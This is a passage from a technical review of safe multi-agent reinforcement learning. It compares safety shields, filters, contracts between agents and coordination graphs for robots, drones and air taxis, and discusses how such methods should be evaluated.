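| Student trained with fixed intervention | 0.28 | 6% | 19.27 |
| Student trained with adaptive intervention | 0.11 | 1% | 21.80 |
| PPO-Lagrangian, without a teacher | 0.68 | 5% | 20.31 |

The adaptive student ended up faster than its teacher and crashed no more often. The most relevant comparison is with the student trained under fixed intervention, because both students had the same reward shaping and weighting. This comparison suggests that adjusting the teacher's involvement made the final policy safer.

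The advantage was smaller in a test with recorded traffic from a US motorway. The adaptive student crashed in 9% of episodes, compared with 15% for PPO-Lagrangian, 11% for a method in which an expert intervenes, and 10% for a student that started from the teacher's policy.

### Keeping the filter and training agents to need it less

If removing the coach is risky, a team could keep it permanently. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for drones and air taxis that stays on after training and uses a barrier function to keep pairs of aircraft apart.

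A filter designed for pairs of aircraft can fail when a third is nearby. An aircraft might have to turn left to avoid one neighbour and right to avoid another, so no manoeuvre avoids both collisions even though each pair could be safe on its own. Calculating the safe region for every group would take far too much computation, so Choi and colleagues train the agents to stay out of such conflicts.

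The first step is to calculate a conflict range, the distance beyond which two aircraft can stay safely apart even if one of them makes the worst possible moves. For the drones, the range is 1 metre and the required separation is 0.5 metres. If an agent has at most one neighbour within range, and is safely placed with respect to each neighbour, it can manoeuvre to stay clear of all of them. But the neighbours' manoeuvres may still conflict with one another, so this doesn't guarantee safety for the whole team.

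The agents spend the first half of training without a filter or penalty. The filter is then turned on, and the separation it enforces grows from zero to the full distance. The agents also receive a penalty when two or more neighbours are within range and at least one is approaching. A single neighbour brings no penalty, because the filter can handle it.

The table compares training methods for six simulated drones that each had to pass through three waypoints. The filter was on in every test, and no two drones came closer together than the required separation.

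| Training | Waypoints reached, out of 3 | Several neighbours within range |
|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 2.11 | 21.9% |
| Filter without gradual introduction | 2.20 | 17.1% |
| Filter introduced gradually | 2.33 | 16.9% |
| Gradual filter, penalty for interventions | 1.74 | 6.9% |
| Gradual filter, penalty for conflicts | 2.42 | 15.1% |

These results support part of each side's argument. Training with the filter helped the drones work with it later, but introducing it gradually helped more. The difference was larger with three drones, where gradual introduction raised the average from 2.17 waypoints to 2.78. This fits the claim that early blocking prevents a team from finding good behaviour.

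The penalty for interventions, which grew with the size of the correction, made the drones too cautious. They had far fewer conflicts but reached fewer waypoints than drones trained without any protection. The narrower penalty for conflicts avoided this problem, though for the drones it was only slightly better than no penalty.

In another test, Choi and colleagues trained drones in groups of four and tested them in a group of eight. All eight reached their goals without a near collision, while two competing methods had near collisions in about 9% of the recorded time steps. Three real drones completed a course in 12.95 seconds, compared with 25.29 seconds for a team trained without the filter. In the slower team, the filter kept one drone away from the others at a waypoint, and that drone had to go round again.

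Air taxis are harder to protect because they can't stop in the air. The simulations covered eight aircraft merging into one route and sixteen on two routes that crossed, with 25 episodes for each method. Near collisions are a share of recorded time steps:

| Training | Merging: travel time | Merging: near collisions | Crossing: travel time | Crossing: near collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter or penalty | 676 s | 0.055% | 987 s | 0.058% |
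| Gradual filter | 618 s | 0.042% | 781 s | 0.129% |
| Gradual filter, penalty for conflicts | 451 s | 0.021% | 661 s | 0.056% |

The full method was fastest in both cases. At the crossing, however, it was no safer than training without a filter, and training with the filter alone more than doubled the rate of near collisions. Aircraft trained with the filter alone may have learned to rely on it in situations it couldn't resolve. Such dependence would cause harm even while the coach is present, although the merging results don't show it.

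### From one learner to a team

Choi and colleagues provide multi-agent evidence that a filter can help a team learn, that introducing it too abruptly can hurt performance, and that penalising interventions can make agents too cautious. They don't report how their teams behave with the filter off, so their results don't show whether the agents became safe on their own. The evidence on that question comes from experiments with single learners, as does the evidence that intervention penalties can reduce dependence on the coach and that changing or gradually reducing the coach's help makes the final policy safer.

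Turchetta and colleagues' argument about rescues should carry over to a team, provided the agents stop learning when the coach leaves. Until the coach first intervenes on any agent, the episode is the same with or without it. But every agent's interventions count toward the limit on harmful episodes without the coach. If ten robots each need 3 rescues per 100 episodes, that limit rises from 3% for one robot to 30% for the team, even if the coach never misses an accident.

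An agent can also depend on the coach without ever needing correction. If a shield always stops orange from stepping into blue, blue can learn that standing next to orange is safe. Without the shield, one bad move by orange causes a collision, because blue has never learned to leave room. Penalizing only orange for interventions wouldn't teach blue to leave that room.

Fading out the coach is harder when several agents learn together. Suppose ten robots were trained using Huang and colleagues' rule with one shared threshold. If nine needed no help and the tenth needed it 30% of the time, the average intervention rate would be 3%. That is below the 5% target, so the rule would reduce supervision of all ten. Separate thresholds would keep the tenth robot under closer supervision, but the other nine would still be learning beside a teammate whose mistakes the coach was correcting.

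## Coaching many agents that each see only part of the scene

The corridor shield receives both agents' proposed actions before either agent moves, so it can check every joint action exactly. This gets harder as the team grows. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions, four have 625 and ten have 9,765,625, and the coach must determine which are safe in each state. It also needs every agent's position and proposed action at every step. Melcer (2025) points out in *Safe Multi-Agent Learning via Shielding in Decentralized Environments* that reliable communication isn't always available, and that even a team with a good radio link needs a safe way to continue when the link fails.

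A local coach watches one agent and needs no communication link. Ten local coaches together have only 50 single actions to check. But a local coach has no information about what the other agents are about to do. If it assumes the worst case, it forbids moves that would be safe with a little coordination, and the team may get nothing done. Researchers who favour local coaches have therefore looked for ways to arrange the coordination before the agents start to move.

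### One coach for each area

ElSayed-Aly and colleagues proposed factored shields as a compromise. These shields still check joint actions, but only among agents in the same area. In the corridor, one shield covers cells 1 to 3 and another covers cells 4 to 6. Agents switch shields when they move between the two areas.

Suppose blue is in cell 3 and orange, in cell 4, proposes to move left. This counts as a request to leave the right-hand shield and join the left-hand one, and both shields must approve it. If blue proposes to stay, the left-hand shield rejects the request because the agents would collide in cell 3. Orange then takes a default safe action, "stay", even if the right-hand shield had approved its departure. A third agent in cell 5 might have planned to step into cell 4 as orange left, so the right-hand shield has to allow for a rejected request and keep other agents out of cell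 4 until orange has gone.

Building a shield takes more work when more agents can be in its area at once, but the size of the whole team doesn't matter. With five moves plus "join" and "leave", each agent has seven options, so a shield for two agents has to consider 49 combinations.

Handovers delay agents. On the four grid maps, where each shield covered a 3×3 block of cells, agents took 0.3 to 2.1 more steps than under a central shield. The reward fell by less than 5 points on three of the maps, but on the MIT map it fell from 73.94 to 37.96. The extra steps account for less than 2 of those 36 points, so something else must have lowered the reward, perhaps collisions with walls, each of which lowers it by 10 points.

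In return, factored shields could protect the four agents on the navigation layouts, where a central shield was impractical. Building the shields took less than two minutes in every case. Four agents is a small team, though, and ElSayed-Aly and colleagues had to choose the areas by hand. The agents still need to communicate with the shield for their area.

### Splitting a central shield into local ones

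*Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes the need for communication. Its algorithm turns a finished central shield into a list of allowed actions for each agent, so that every combination of listed actions is safe. For each state, it starts with one safe joint action, then tries adding single actions to the lists, checking every new combination that each addition would create.

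Suppose the algorithm starts in the corridor with both agents staying. It can add "left" to blue's list but not "right", because blue would run into orange. After checking orange's moves against both of blue's, it can add "right" to orange's list but not "left". The finished lists allow four of the six safe joint actions. If the algorithm instead starts with both agents moving right, it can add blue's other two moves but none of orange's. Blue may then make any move but orange has to move right, so the lists allow only three joint actions.

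Melcer and colleagues describe this as giving one agent the right of way. Drivers at a stop sign don't need to talk because they all know the same order of priority. The local shields similarly follow an order that the algorithm fixes in advance.

Each local shield must also track the central shield's state without access to the other agents' actions. In one example, several agents each control a water valve and can see only whether water is flowing. An open valve doesn't always produce a flow, so an agent that sees no water can't tell whether a teammate has closed its valve. If the next safety rule depends on whether that valve is closed, the local shields can't determine which rule applies. The algorithm therefore rejects any action that would create this ambiguity, even if the action is safe.

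In several tasks, agents with local shields performed about as well as agents with a central shield. A project poster by Melcer (2024) reports that shielded agents never collided during training or evaluation in grid worlds, including a task in which the agents had momentum, while unshielded agents collided thousands of times during training. The algorithm saves communication while the agents act, but it works by splitting a central shield, so it doesn't avoid the computation that limited ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' central shields to two agents.

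### What partial observation costs

The 2022 algorithm assumes that all agents see the same safety-relevant information. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) drops this assumption. If several states look the same to an agent, it has to use the same list of allowed actions in all of them. The list can then contain only actions that are acceptable in every one of those states, and there may be none.

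Their example has two agents with two actions, A and B. In one state the agents have to choose the same action, and in another they have to choose different ones. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart. If the algorithm makes agent 1 always choose A, agent 2 needs to choose A in one state and B in the other, which it can't do. But if agent 2 always chooses A, agent 1 can adapt to the state, and the team is safe.

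A large environment involves many choices like this, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of states. Melcer and colleagues write all the requirements as one logical formula, including that every observation must leave the agent at least one action and that no combination of listed actions may be unsafe. A SAT solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy such a formula, then searches for lists that work.

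The search always stops, but it sometimes reports failure when a shield exists. The general problem is undecidable, which means no algorithm can give the right answer in every case. Letting the agents use their recent observations as well as the current one can help, though Melcer warns that a longer history can make construction time grow exponentially. When the method did find a shield, the agents committed no violations and generally learned their tasks well.

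*Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (April 2026) also gives the local shields a memory. In its most extreme example, two agents on a small grid can't see anything, so their observations never change. No list based on the current observation could guide them both to their targets. The designer instead writes a sequence of safe positions for the team. Each local shield steps through the sequence, and the agents reach their targets without colliding or communicating.

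This requires a lot of prior knowledge, because the designer has to write the safety process by hand and describe the possible starting states, the effect of every joint action and what each agent sees in each state. The tests also count a collision only when two agents end up in the same cell, so agents may swap cells, a move the corridor shield has to prevent.

The table shows results for the less restrictive of two shields on a 4×4 grid with nine obstacles, where agents picked at random from their allowed actions:

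| Agents | Cells each agent can see in each direction | All agents reached their targets | Shield had no safe action to offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 29.5% | 32.5% |
| 2 | 1 | 90.6% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 92.9% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 25.6% | 41.4% |
| 3 | 2 | 53.3% | 2.2% |

None of these runs had a collision, whereas without a shield 72.7% of runs with two agents and 96.9% with three ended in one. But a run in which the shield has no safe action left is a separate outcome in these experiments. A real robot would still have to act at that point, and it might hit another robot. With three agents, letting each see one cell further nearly eliminated these cases.

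### Promises between agents

Suppose blue and orange stand on opposite sides of a doorway that is wide enough for one. Each can enter or wait:

| | Orange waits | Orange enters |
|---|---|---|
| Blue waits | safe | safe |
| Blue enters | safe | collision |

Suppose two agents need to go through a door and would collide if they entered at the same time. A cautious local coach allows a move only if it is safe whatever the other agent does. This rule keeps both agents from entering, so they never collide, but they wait forever.

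Now suppose orange promises to wait until blue has cleared the doorway, and blue promises not to turn back afterwards. Each agent's coach enforces its promise by blocking any move that would break it. Blue's coach can therefore let blue enter. Once blue is through, orange's coach can let orange enter, because blue can't come back. The agents don't need to exchange messages, but orange must be able to see when the doorway is clear. The promises don't force blue to move, and if blue stays put, so does orange. Only the task reward gives blue a reason to go.

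*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) calls such a set of promises a contract. Before training, software goes through a long list of candidate contracts and certifies those that pass two tests. First, keeping all the promises must be enough to satisfy the team's safety rule. Second, the agents must be able to keep them from the start, which means that every agent always has at least one allowed action and that no combination of allowed actions breaks a promise, now or later. The software runs the second test by repeatedly deleting states, much as it would for a central shield.

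Blue's safety depends on orange's promise, and orange's safety depends on blue's promise. The reasoning is sound despite this circular dependence because the software checks all the promises together and shows that the coaches can enforce them at the same time.

Melcer and colleagues' algorithm could also get the agents through this doorway. It could start with both agents waiting, add "enter" to blue's list, and then reject it for orange. But it assigns the right of way without considering which order earns more reward. If orange is carrying an urgent load, for example, letting orange go first would be better. Adalat and colleagues keep a library of certified contracts, which could include both orders, and let the team find out which works best.

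A bandit algorithm makes this choice. (The name comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", where a gambler has to find the machine that pays best.) The team trains under one contract for a block of 5 or 10 episodes, and the algorithm records the average return. Once it has tried every contract, it picks the one with the highest score:

score = recent average return + β√(ln(1 + N)/n)

Here n is the number of blocks the team has spent under that contract and N is the total for all contracts. Older blocks count for less, because the agents are still learning and a contract that worked badly at first may work well later. β sets how strongly the algorithm favours contracts it has tried less often.

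Suppose β is 1. "Blue first" has averaged 6 over four blocks, and "orange first" has averaged 5.5 in its only block. Their scores are 6.67 and 6.84, so the algorithm tries "orange first" again. Trying different contracts doesn't endanger the team, because every contract in the library is certified and the algorithm only switches between episodes. But there is no proof that it will settle on the best contract, and the library may not contain one that allows the best safe policy.

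### Six tests of contracts

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts in six environments. The table gives the safety rule for each, along with the number of contracts the software considered and certified:

| Environment | Safety rule | Considered | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Agents make no failed attempts to pick up food | 4,097 | 390 |
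| Flatland | Trains don't become deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 |
| Connector | Agents keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 |
| RWARE | Warehouse robots make way for a robot carrying a requested shelf | 1,369 | 16 |
| Pressure Plate | A runner can always get back through the doors behind it | 2 | 1 |

In Pressure Plate, a real version of the doorway problem, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to the goal. A cautious local shield has to guard against a door-holder walking away and trapping the runner, so it keeps the runner out of both doorways. Under the certified contract, the holders must stay on their plates until the runner reaches the goal, so the runner's shield can let it through.

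The comparison covered 15 algorithm variants: five ordinary learning algorithms, three with safety constraints, five with conventional shields and two with contracts. Each ran three times for a million steps. In Car Platoon, Level-Based Foraging and Flatland, the teams with contracts earned more reward than those with ordinary local shields, and nearly as much as a team with a central controller and a central shield. In the other three environments, no ordinary local shield could enforce the full rule and still leave every agent an action. Adalat and colleagues plot the rewards without giving figures, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

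Using contracts added almost no training time. Runs with one of the two contract algorithms took between 0.73 and 1.04 hours, slightly less than the same algorithm took with conventional local shields in the four environments where both ran. But these times exclude building the library, which would be harder for a large team. The software has to consider the states of the whole environment together with the status of every promise, and the number of possible contracts multiplies with each added agent.

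The experiments don't show how serious this is, because five of the environments had only two learning agents and Pressure Plate had three. The evidence for the bandit is also limited. In Pressure Plate it had only one contract to choose from. In Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to zero because the bandit would otherwise have kept choosing contracts that were safe but earned little.

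It is also unclear how much contracts improve on Melcer and colleagues' method. The ordinary local shields in the comparison had to be safe against anything a teammate might do, whereas Melcer and colleagues' lists only have to be safe against the actions on the teammates' lists. Because this requirement is easier to meet, the method might have produced usable shields in some environments where the ordinary ones failed.

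### Splitting the cost between pairs

Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson (2026), in *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, handle larger teams by doing without a shield. Their method uses a coordination graph, which connects agents whose actions affect each other, and learns values for each connected pair. Ten agents form 45 pairs. If each agent has five actions, the method needs 1,125 values in each situation, instead of 9,765,625 for every combination of the whole team's actions. All pairs share one network, so the number of networks doesn't grow with the team.

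A collision cost doesn't split into a separate cost for each agent, but it does split into costs for pairs, because every collision between two agents belongs to one pair. For each pair, the network estimates the future task reward and, separately, a safety score that falls with every expected collision. The agents choose the joint action with the highest total of:

task value + λ × safety score

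In the paper's example, the first action has a task value of 10 and a safety score of −5, and the second has 9 and −1. The first is better when λ is zero, but when λ is 0.5 the totals are 7.5 and 8.5, so the second is better. Training adjusts λ as other constrained methods do, but because the network keeps the task and safety estimates separate, an operator can also change λ afterwards without retraining the team.

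The agents still have to agree on a joint action, because a move that is best for one pair may be bad for another pair. They do this by passing messages. For each of its possible moves, an agent learns the best total that each of its pairs could achieve if the other agent responded well. It adds up these totals and passes on the result, and after several rounds it picks its best move. This finds the best joint action if the graph has no loops. If three or more agents are all connected to one another, the graph has loops, and the agents may settle on a worse joint action.

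Amaya-Corredor and colleagues call this method fully decentralised because no agent needs the whole state. But each pair needs both agents' positions and speeds, and the agents exchange several rounds of messages before every move. A team that loses its radio link therefore couldn't use this method, though it could still use Melcer and colleagues' local shields.

The tests used Simple Spread, in which agents must cover landmarks without colliding, with teams of 3, 4, 6 and 10. Changing λ in one trained model gave a range of trade-offs between coverage and safety. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues report that the best of these matched or beat the coverage of all five competing methods at any given level of safety. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because the paper's text gives coverage of 70–82% for three agents while its chart stops at 50%. With ten agents, MAPPO achieved similar coverage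 at some settings, though less consistently. Agents in the larger teams were also smaller, which made collisions easier to avoid.

None of this rules out collisions, and a higher λ doesn't always reduce them. When λ was 5 or more, the agents moved so erratically to escape every predicted collision that they sometimes ran into each other. The convergence proofs also assume that an agent's next state depends only on its own state and action, so they don't cover tasks such as carrying a shared payload, where each robot's push moves the others.

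Some safety rules can't be reduced to rules about pairs of agents. If a lift can carry two robots but not three, for example, no pair is penalised for riding together, but all three would overload it. The method's mathematics allows for groups of three, though the experiments only used pairs. Each group of three has 125 joint actions, and ten agents form 120 such groups, which makes 15,000 values in each situation. That is still far fewer than a central coach would have to consider.

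## How a safety coach should be evaluated

Researchers on each side can point to experiments in which their method won, partly because they measure different things. Those who build shields often count violations from the first training step, or prove that there can't be any. Those who build the safety constraint into the learners usually emphasise the safety cost and reward of the trained team.

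### How both teams can win

Suppose two teams each train for 1,000 episodes. Team A has no coach, and its collision rate falls evenly from 0.50 per episode to zero, averaging 0.25, for a total of 250 collisions. Team B has a coach that holds the rate at 0.01, for a total of 10 collisions, but the rate rises to 0.20 when engineers remove the coach. Team A earns a task return of 8 and Team B earns 9. The safety budget is 0.05 collisions per episode.

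| Measure | Team A | Team B | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions during training | 250 | 10 | B |
| Final collision rate, B's coach on | 0 | 0.01 | A, narrowly |
| Final collision rate, B's coach off | 0 | 0.20 | A |
| Task return | 8 | 9 | B |
| Return counted only within budget, B's coach on | 8 | 9 | B |
| Return counted only within budget, B's coach off | 8 | 0 | A |

The total harm depends on how long people use the teams. Without its coach, B has one collision every five episodes, so it catches up with A's total after 1,200 episodes of use. If the coach stays on, that takes 24,000 episodes.

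The result also depends on when training stops. After 600 episodes, A's collision rate is still 0.20, no better than B's rate without a coach at the end of training.

### Defining the measures

**Total violations during training** should include every violation by every agent, including those caused by random moves. Papers often plot a rate instead, which can make a large total look small. For example, Du and colleagues set a limit of one expected collision per agent in each 100-step episode, or 0.01 per step. Over their 10 million training steps, an agent exactly at that limit throughout would have collided about 100,000 times.

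**Final safety cost** is the finished team's average cost per episode. It can be a total for the team or an average over its members, and the choice affects whether a team counts as within budget. Patel and Truong average over the agents, following SafePO, a library of algorithms that Ji, Zhang and colleagues released with a set of test environments in *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023). Under this average, a team of six agents with a budget of 25 would be within budget even if one agent had a cost of 150, as long as the other five had none.

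**Task return** should leave out the coach's penalties and bonuses. Otherwise, a penalised team can score lower than an unpenalised one that behaves identically. Du and colleagues report an average reward of 2,606 for SS-MARL and 2,323 for InforMARL with three agents. They don't say whether InforMARL's figure includes its collision penalty. If it does, the penalty accounts for some of the gap.

**Return counted only within budget**, also called feasible return, combines reward and safety:

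feasible return = task return if the safety cost is within budget, otherwise 0

This works only if returns are positive. On one navigation task in Patel and Truong's tests, MACPO had a return of −0.12, so a score of zero for breaking the budget would have been an improvement. (They left the score blank instead.)

Patel and Truong's main results use the best checkpoint within budget, which favours checkpoints that pass by luck. If a policy slightly over budget has a 10% chance of passing each check, it has an 88% chance of passing at least one of 20 independent checks.

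The choice of measure can change which method looks better. On a task where two agents control a simulated runner called a half-cheetah, Co2PO beat MAPPO-Lagrangian on feasible return, 2,054 to 1,904. But Co2PO's final cost was 15.17, compared with 1.10 for MAPPO-Lagrangian. Its highest cost at any checkpoint was 133, compared with 3, and it took 1.7 million steps to meet the budget, compared with 16,000.

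**Intervention rate** is the share of steps at which the coach replaces a proposed action. A low rate may mean that the learners are behaving safely or that the coach is missing unsafe actions, so the rate is informative only alongside the number of violations.

A coach that gives each agent a list of allowed actions never replaces the action an agent chooses. Adalat and colleagues score this kind of coach by dividing the number of actions on the list by the number available. If the blue agent can move left, move right or stay, and its list leaves out moving right, the score is 2/3. They warn against maximising this score, because a long list can contain many useless actions and still leave out the one the team needs.

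**Added time and computation** includes the work of building the coach, the extra training time and any delay before each action. If the coach doubles the training time, a fair comparison should also include an uncoached team trained for twice as long.

### Isolating the coach's effect

A coach that both penalises and corrects agents changes two things at once. To separate them, researchers need to train several teams that are otherwise identical:

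| Training condition | What the coach does | What it helps to show |
|---|---|---|
| No coach | Nothing | How the team learns by itself |
| Penalty only | Deducts points for unsafe proposals but lets them through | The effect of changing rewards |
| Correction only | Replaces unsafe proposals without deducting points | The effect of changing actions |
| Both | Replaces unsafe proposals and deducts points | Whether the two work better together |
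| Random correction | Replaces actions at random, as often as the real coach | Whether it matters when the coach intervenes |

The penalty must apply to the same proposals in each condition that uses it. If one team loses points for collisions and another for attempted collisions, the experiment also compares two kinds of penalty.

The first four conditions are all necessary because the effect of a penalty can depend on whether the coach also corrects actions. Suppose that, when tested without the coach, the team trained with no coach has 20 collisions per 100 episodes, the team trained with only penalties has 10, the team trained with only correction has 30, and the team trained with both has 4. The penalty prevents 10 collisions when used alone but 26 when added to correction. An experiment that compared only the team trained with no coach and the team trained with both would not show this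 difference.

The random coach helps show how much of the real coach's benefit comes from making robots stop more often, since robots that keep stopping will probably collide less even if they stop at the wrong times. Suppose a team has 40 collisions per 100 episodes without a coach, 25 with the random coach, and 10 with the real one. Half of the improvement then comes from braking more often, regardless of timing. The random coach should use the same replacement actions as the real one, or the test can't separate the effect of when the coach intervenes from the effect of which actions it chooses.

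Wang and colleagues ran a related test by training a version of SMALL with a random embedding, but they didn't hold the number of penalties constant.

After training, researchers should test every team with the coach on and off. The policies should stop learning during these tests, and both tests should use the same starting positions so that neither is easier by chance.

Removing a component from a trained team tests something different from training a new team without it. Patel and Truong trained agents without Co2PO's message board, and those agents learned to manage without messages, so the results don't show what would happen if the board failed after training.

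Hamilton and colleagues' study of spacecraft docking comes closest to the full design, but it had only one learner, no random filter, and different penalties for filtered and unfiltered agents.

Methods also need the same safety budget for their task returns to be comparable. Du and colleagues trained SS-MARL with limits of one and six expected collisions per agent in each episode. The average number of collisions settled near the limit each time, and the agents with the looser limit took shorter, riskier routes. If two methods were trained with these different limits, the one with the looser limit could look more efficient simply because it was allowed more collisions.

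### What counts as harm in the test environments

The word "cost" covers very different kinds of harm:

| Environment | Who the agents are | What counts as harm | Use in 2026 research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-Gymnasium, speed tasks | Controllers for different parts of one simulated body | Moving too fast | Patel and Truong |
| Safety-Gymnasium, MultiGoal tasks | Robots moving to goals in a shared space | Entering hazards or making unsafe contact | Patel and Truong |
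| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo | Usually controllers for parts of one simulated body | Entering unsafe areas | Safety-Gymnasium's speed tasks use a similar division of the body |
| Safe MPE, the safety version of the particle environment | Simple bodies moving on a flat surface | Collisions | Amaya-Corredor and colleagues, and Keddouri and colleagues, used a related task, Simple Spread |
| LaMaSafe | Grid agents, simulated robots or cars | Collisions, entering hazards, touching vases or breaking traffic rules | Wang and colleagues |

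In one of the speed tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, two agents each control four joints of the same four-legged robot. They have to work together to make it walk, but there is no second robot to collide with.

This limits what Co2PO's results on the speed tasks show about collisions. The MultiGoal tasks are more relevant to separate robots, but each was either too easy or too hard for every method Patel and Truong tested. None of these tasks can therefore show which method is best at staying within a budget.

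Safety-Gymnasium also includes tasks in which two robotic hands throw and catch a ball. In these tasks, harm means bending a finger too far. One joint can move 20 degrees either way, but each step it spends beyond 10 degrees has a cost of 1. A constraint like this could protect the robot from damage, but it has little to do with preventing accidents between agents.

In LaMaSafe's robot tasks, two agents less than a metre apart count as having collided. On the motorway, a crash adds 5 to the cost and breaking a traffic rule adds 1, so a total of 5 could mean one crash or five broken traffic rules. Wang and colleagues also write that each violation adds 1 to the cost in their evaluation, which would make a crash count the same as a broken traffic rule. Reporting crashes and broken traffic rules separately would show how many of each occurred.

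LaMaSafe's rewards have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues define the reward in the robot tasks as minus the distance to the goal, so it can never be positive, but they report positive rewards, including 11.6 for SMALL. The reported figures must use some other formula or scale.

Benchmarks can also become hard to run. Safety Gym depended on an interface to MuJoCo that lost support after 2021, and Ji and colleagues replaced Safety Gym with Safety-Gymnasium. Researchers were still using Safety-Gymnasium in 2026, so it remains usable, but their use doesn't show that anyone is actively maintaining it.

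Results can conflict even on the same benchmark. On the half-cheetah task with two agents, Ji and colleagues found that MACPO reached 49% of ordinary MAPPO's reward and exceeded the cost limit by 28%, while MAPPO-Lagrangian reached 35% and had almost no cost. Patel and Truong used the same library and found the opposite ranking on reward, with 657 for MACPO and 1,882 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, and both stayed well under the cost limit. Differences in training length, settings or software versions might explain this. Researchers should therefore rerun older methods themselves instead of copying published scores.

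### Few training runs and rare accidents

Reinforcement learning depends on chance because the initial networks and the random moves differ between runs, so researchers repeat training with different random seeds, the numbers that determine both. Patel and Truong, Wang and colleagues, and Adalat and colleagues all used three runs per method.

Three runs per method are enough to detect only large differences. The gap between two methods' averages has to be roughly 2.8 times its standard error (a measure of its uncertainty) to pass the usual 95% test. Co2PO's lead over MAPPO-Lagrangian on the half-cheetah task is about 2.5 standard errors, so the result on this task alone is inconclusive. Co2PO also led on the other three speed tasks, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

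Wang and colleagues' main result in the easiest Ant task is stronger. If the spreads they report are standard deviations, the fall in violation cost from 22.4 to 5.8 is about five standard errors. But the difference between SMALL (5.8) and the version that used raw observations (9.6) is only about one standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

Averages can also hide dangerous periods. Ji and colleagues grouped training results by how far the cost was above or below the limit. In their single-agent tests, PPO-Lagrangian spent more time both far above and far below the limit than CPO, a method related to MACPO. The two methods could have the same average cost even though PPO-Lagrangian's cost varied much more. Reporting the worst episodes, or the share of episodes above a serious level of harm, would show the difference.

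Rare accidents may not appear in a test at all. If the probability of a violation in each episode is p and the episodes are independent, the probability of N clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ᴺ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this equal to 0.05:

(1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N

So 100 clean episodes are compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. The approximation is poor for very small samples, so the table uses the exact formula:

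| Clean result | Runs | Highest plausible violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues' small vehicles | 2 | 78% |
| Dawood and colleagues' real robots | 10 | 26% |
| Def-MARL's three-drone corridor test | 16 | 17% |
| *MAMPS* in simulation | 500 | 0.6% |
| Dawood and colleagues' simulation | 1,000 | 0.3% |

To support a claim of at most one violation per 1,000 episodes with 95% confidence, a team would need about 3,000 episodes without a violation. A single violation in N episodes raises the upper limit on the violation rate from about 3/N to 4.7/N.

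These limits apply only to conditions like those in the test. A thousand clean episodes in an open field are little evidence that a team will be safe in a narrow doorway. The limits also apply only to the trained team that was tested, not to the training method. If three training runs all produce safe teams, the same formula gives an upper limit of 63% on the share of future runs that could produce unsafe ones. Reducing this uncertainty requires more training runs, because more test episodes only measure the teams already trained.

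A proof can cover cases that no test includes, but it applies only if the model is right. Adalat and colleagues rely on a proof of safety, and the learning curves in their main text show only reward. Also counting violations would check the model with little extra work, since even one violation would reveal an error in the model or the software.

### Gaps in the main studies

The table shows how well some of the main studies cover training and use. "Not reported" means the paper gives no such result, and a dash marks an unverified entry.

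| Study | Harm during training | Test without the coach | Number of agents | Hardware trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ElSayed-Aly and colleagues | Collision counts | — | 2–4 | — |
| Mguni and colleagues | Total violation cost | — | 1, plus the coach | — |
| Gu and colleagues | — | No coach to remove | Several, usually sharing one body | — |
| Du and colleagues | Cost per step | No coach to remove | 2–9 in training, up to 96 in tests | 3 and 6 small vehicles |
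| Choi and colleagues (drones and air taxis) | — | Not reported | 3–16 | 3 drones |
| Patel and Truong | Cost at checkpoints | Not reported for the message board | 2–6 in the speed tasks | Not reported |
| Wang and colleagues | Not reported separately | Not reported separately | 2 or 5 | Not reported |
| Adalat and colleagues | Proof instead of counts in the main text | Not reported; the shields stay on | 2–3 | Not reported |

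Testing the team without its coach matters more for some of these studies than for others. Wang and colleagues' coach changes only the rewards, so it never corrects the trained team's actions. Adalat and colleagues intend their shields to stay on, so removing the shields would test what happens if one fails, not how the team normally operates.

The hardware trials also differ in what they test. In Du and colleagues' trial, the trained policies steered simulated points, and a separate controller made each vehicle follow its point. A motion-capture system supplied the vehicles' positions. The trial showed that small vehicles could follow the planned routes without colliding, but it didn't test whether the policies could cope with errors from onboard sensors.
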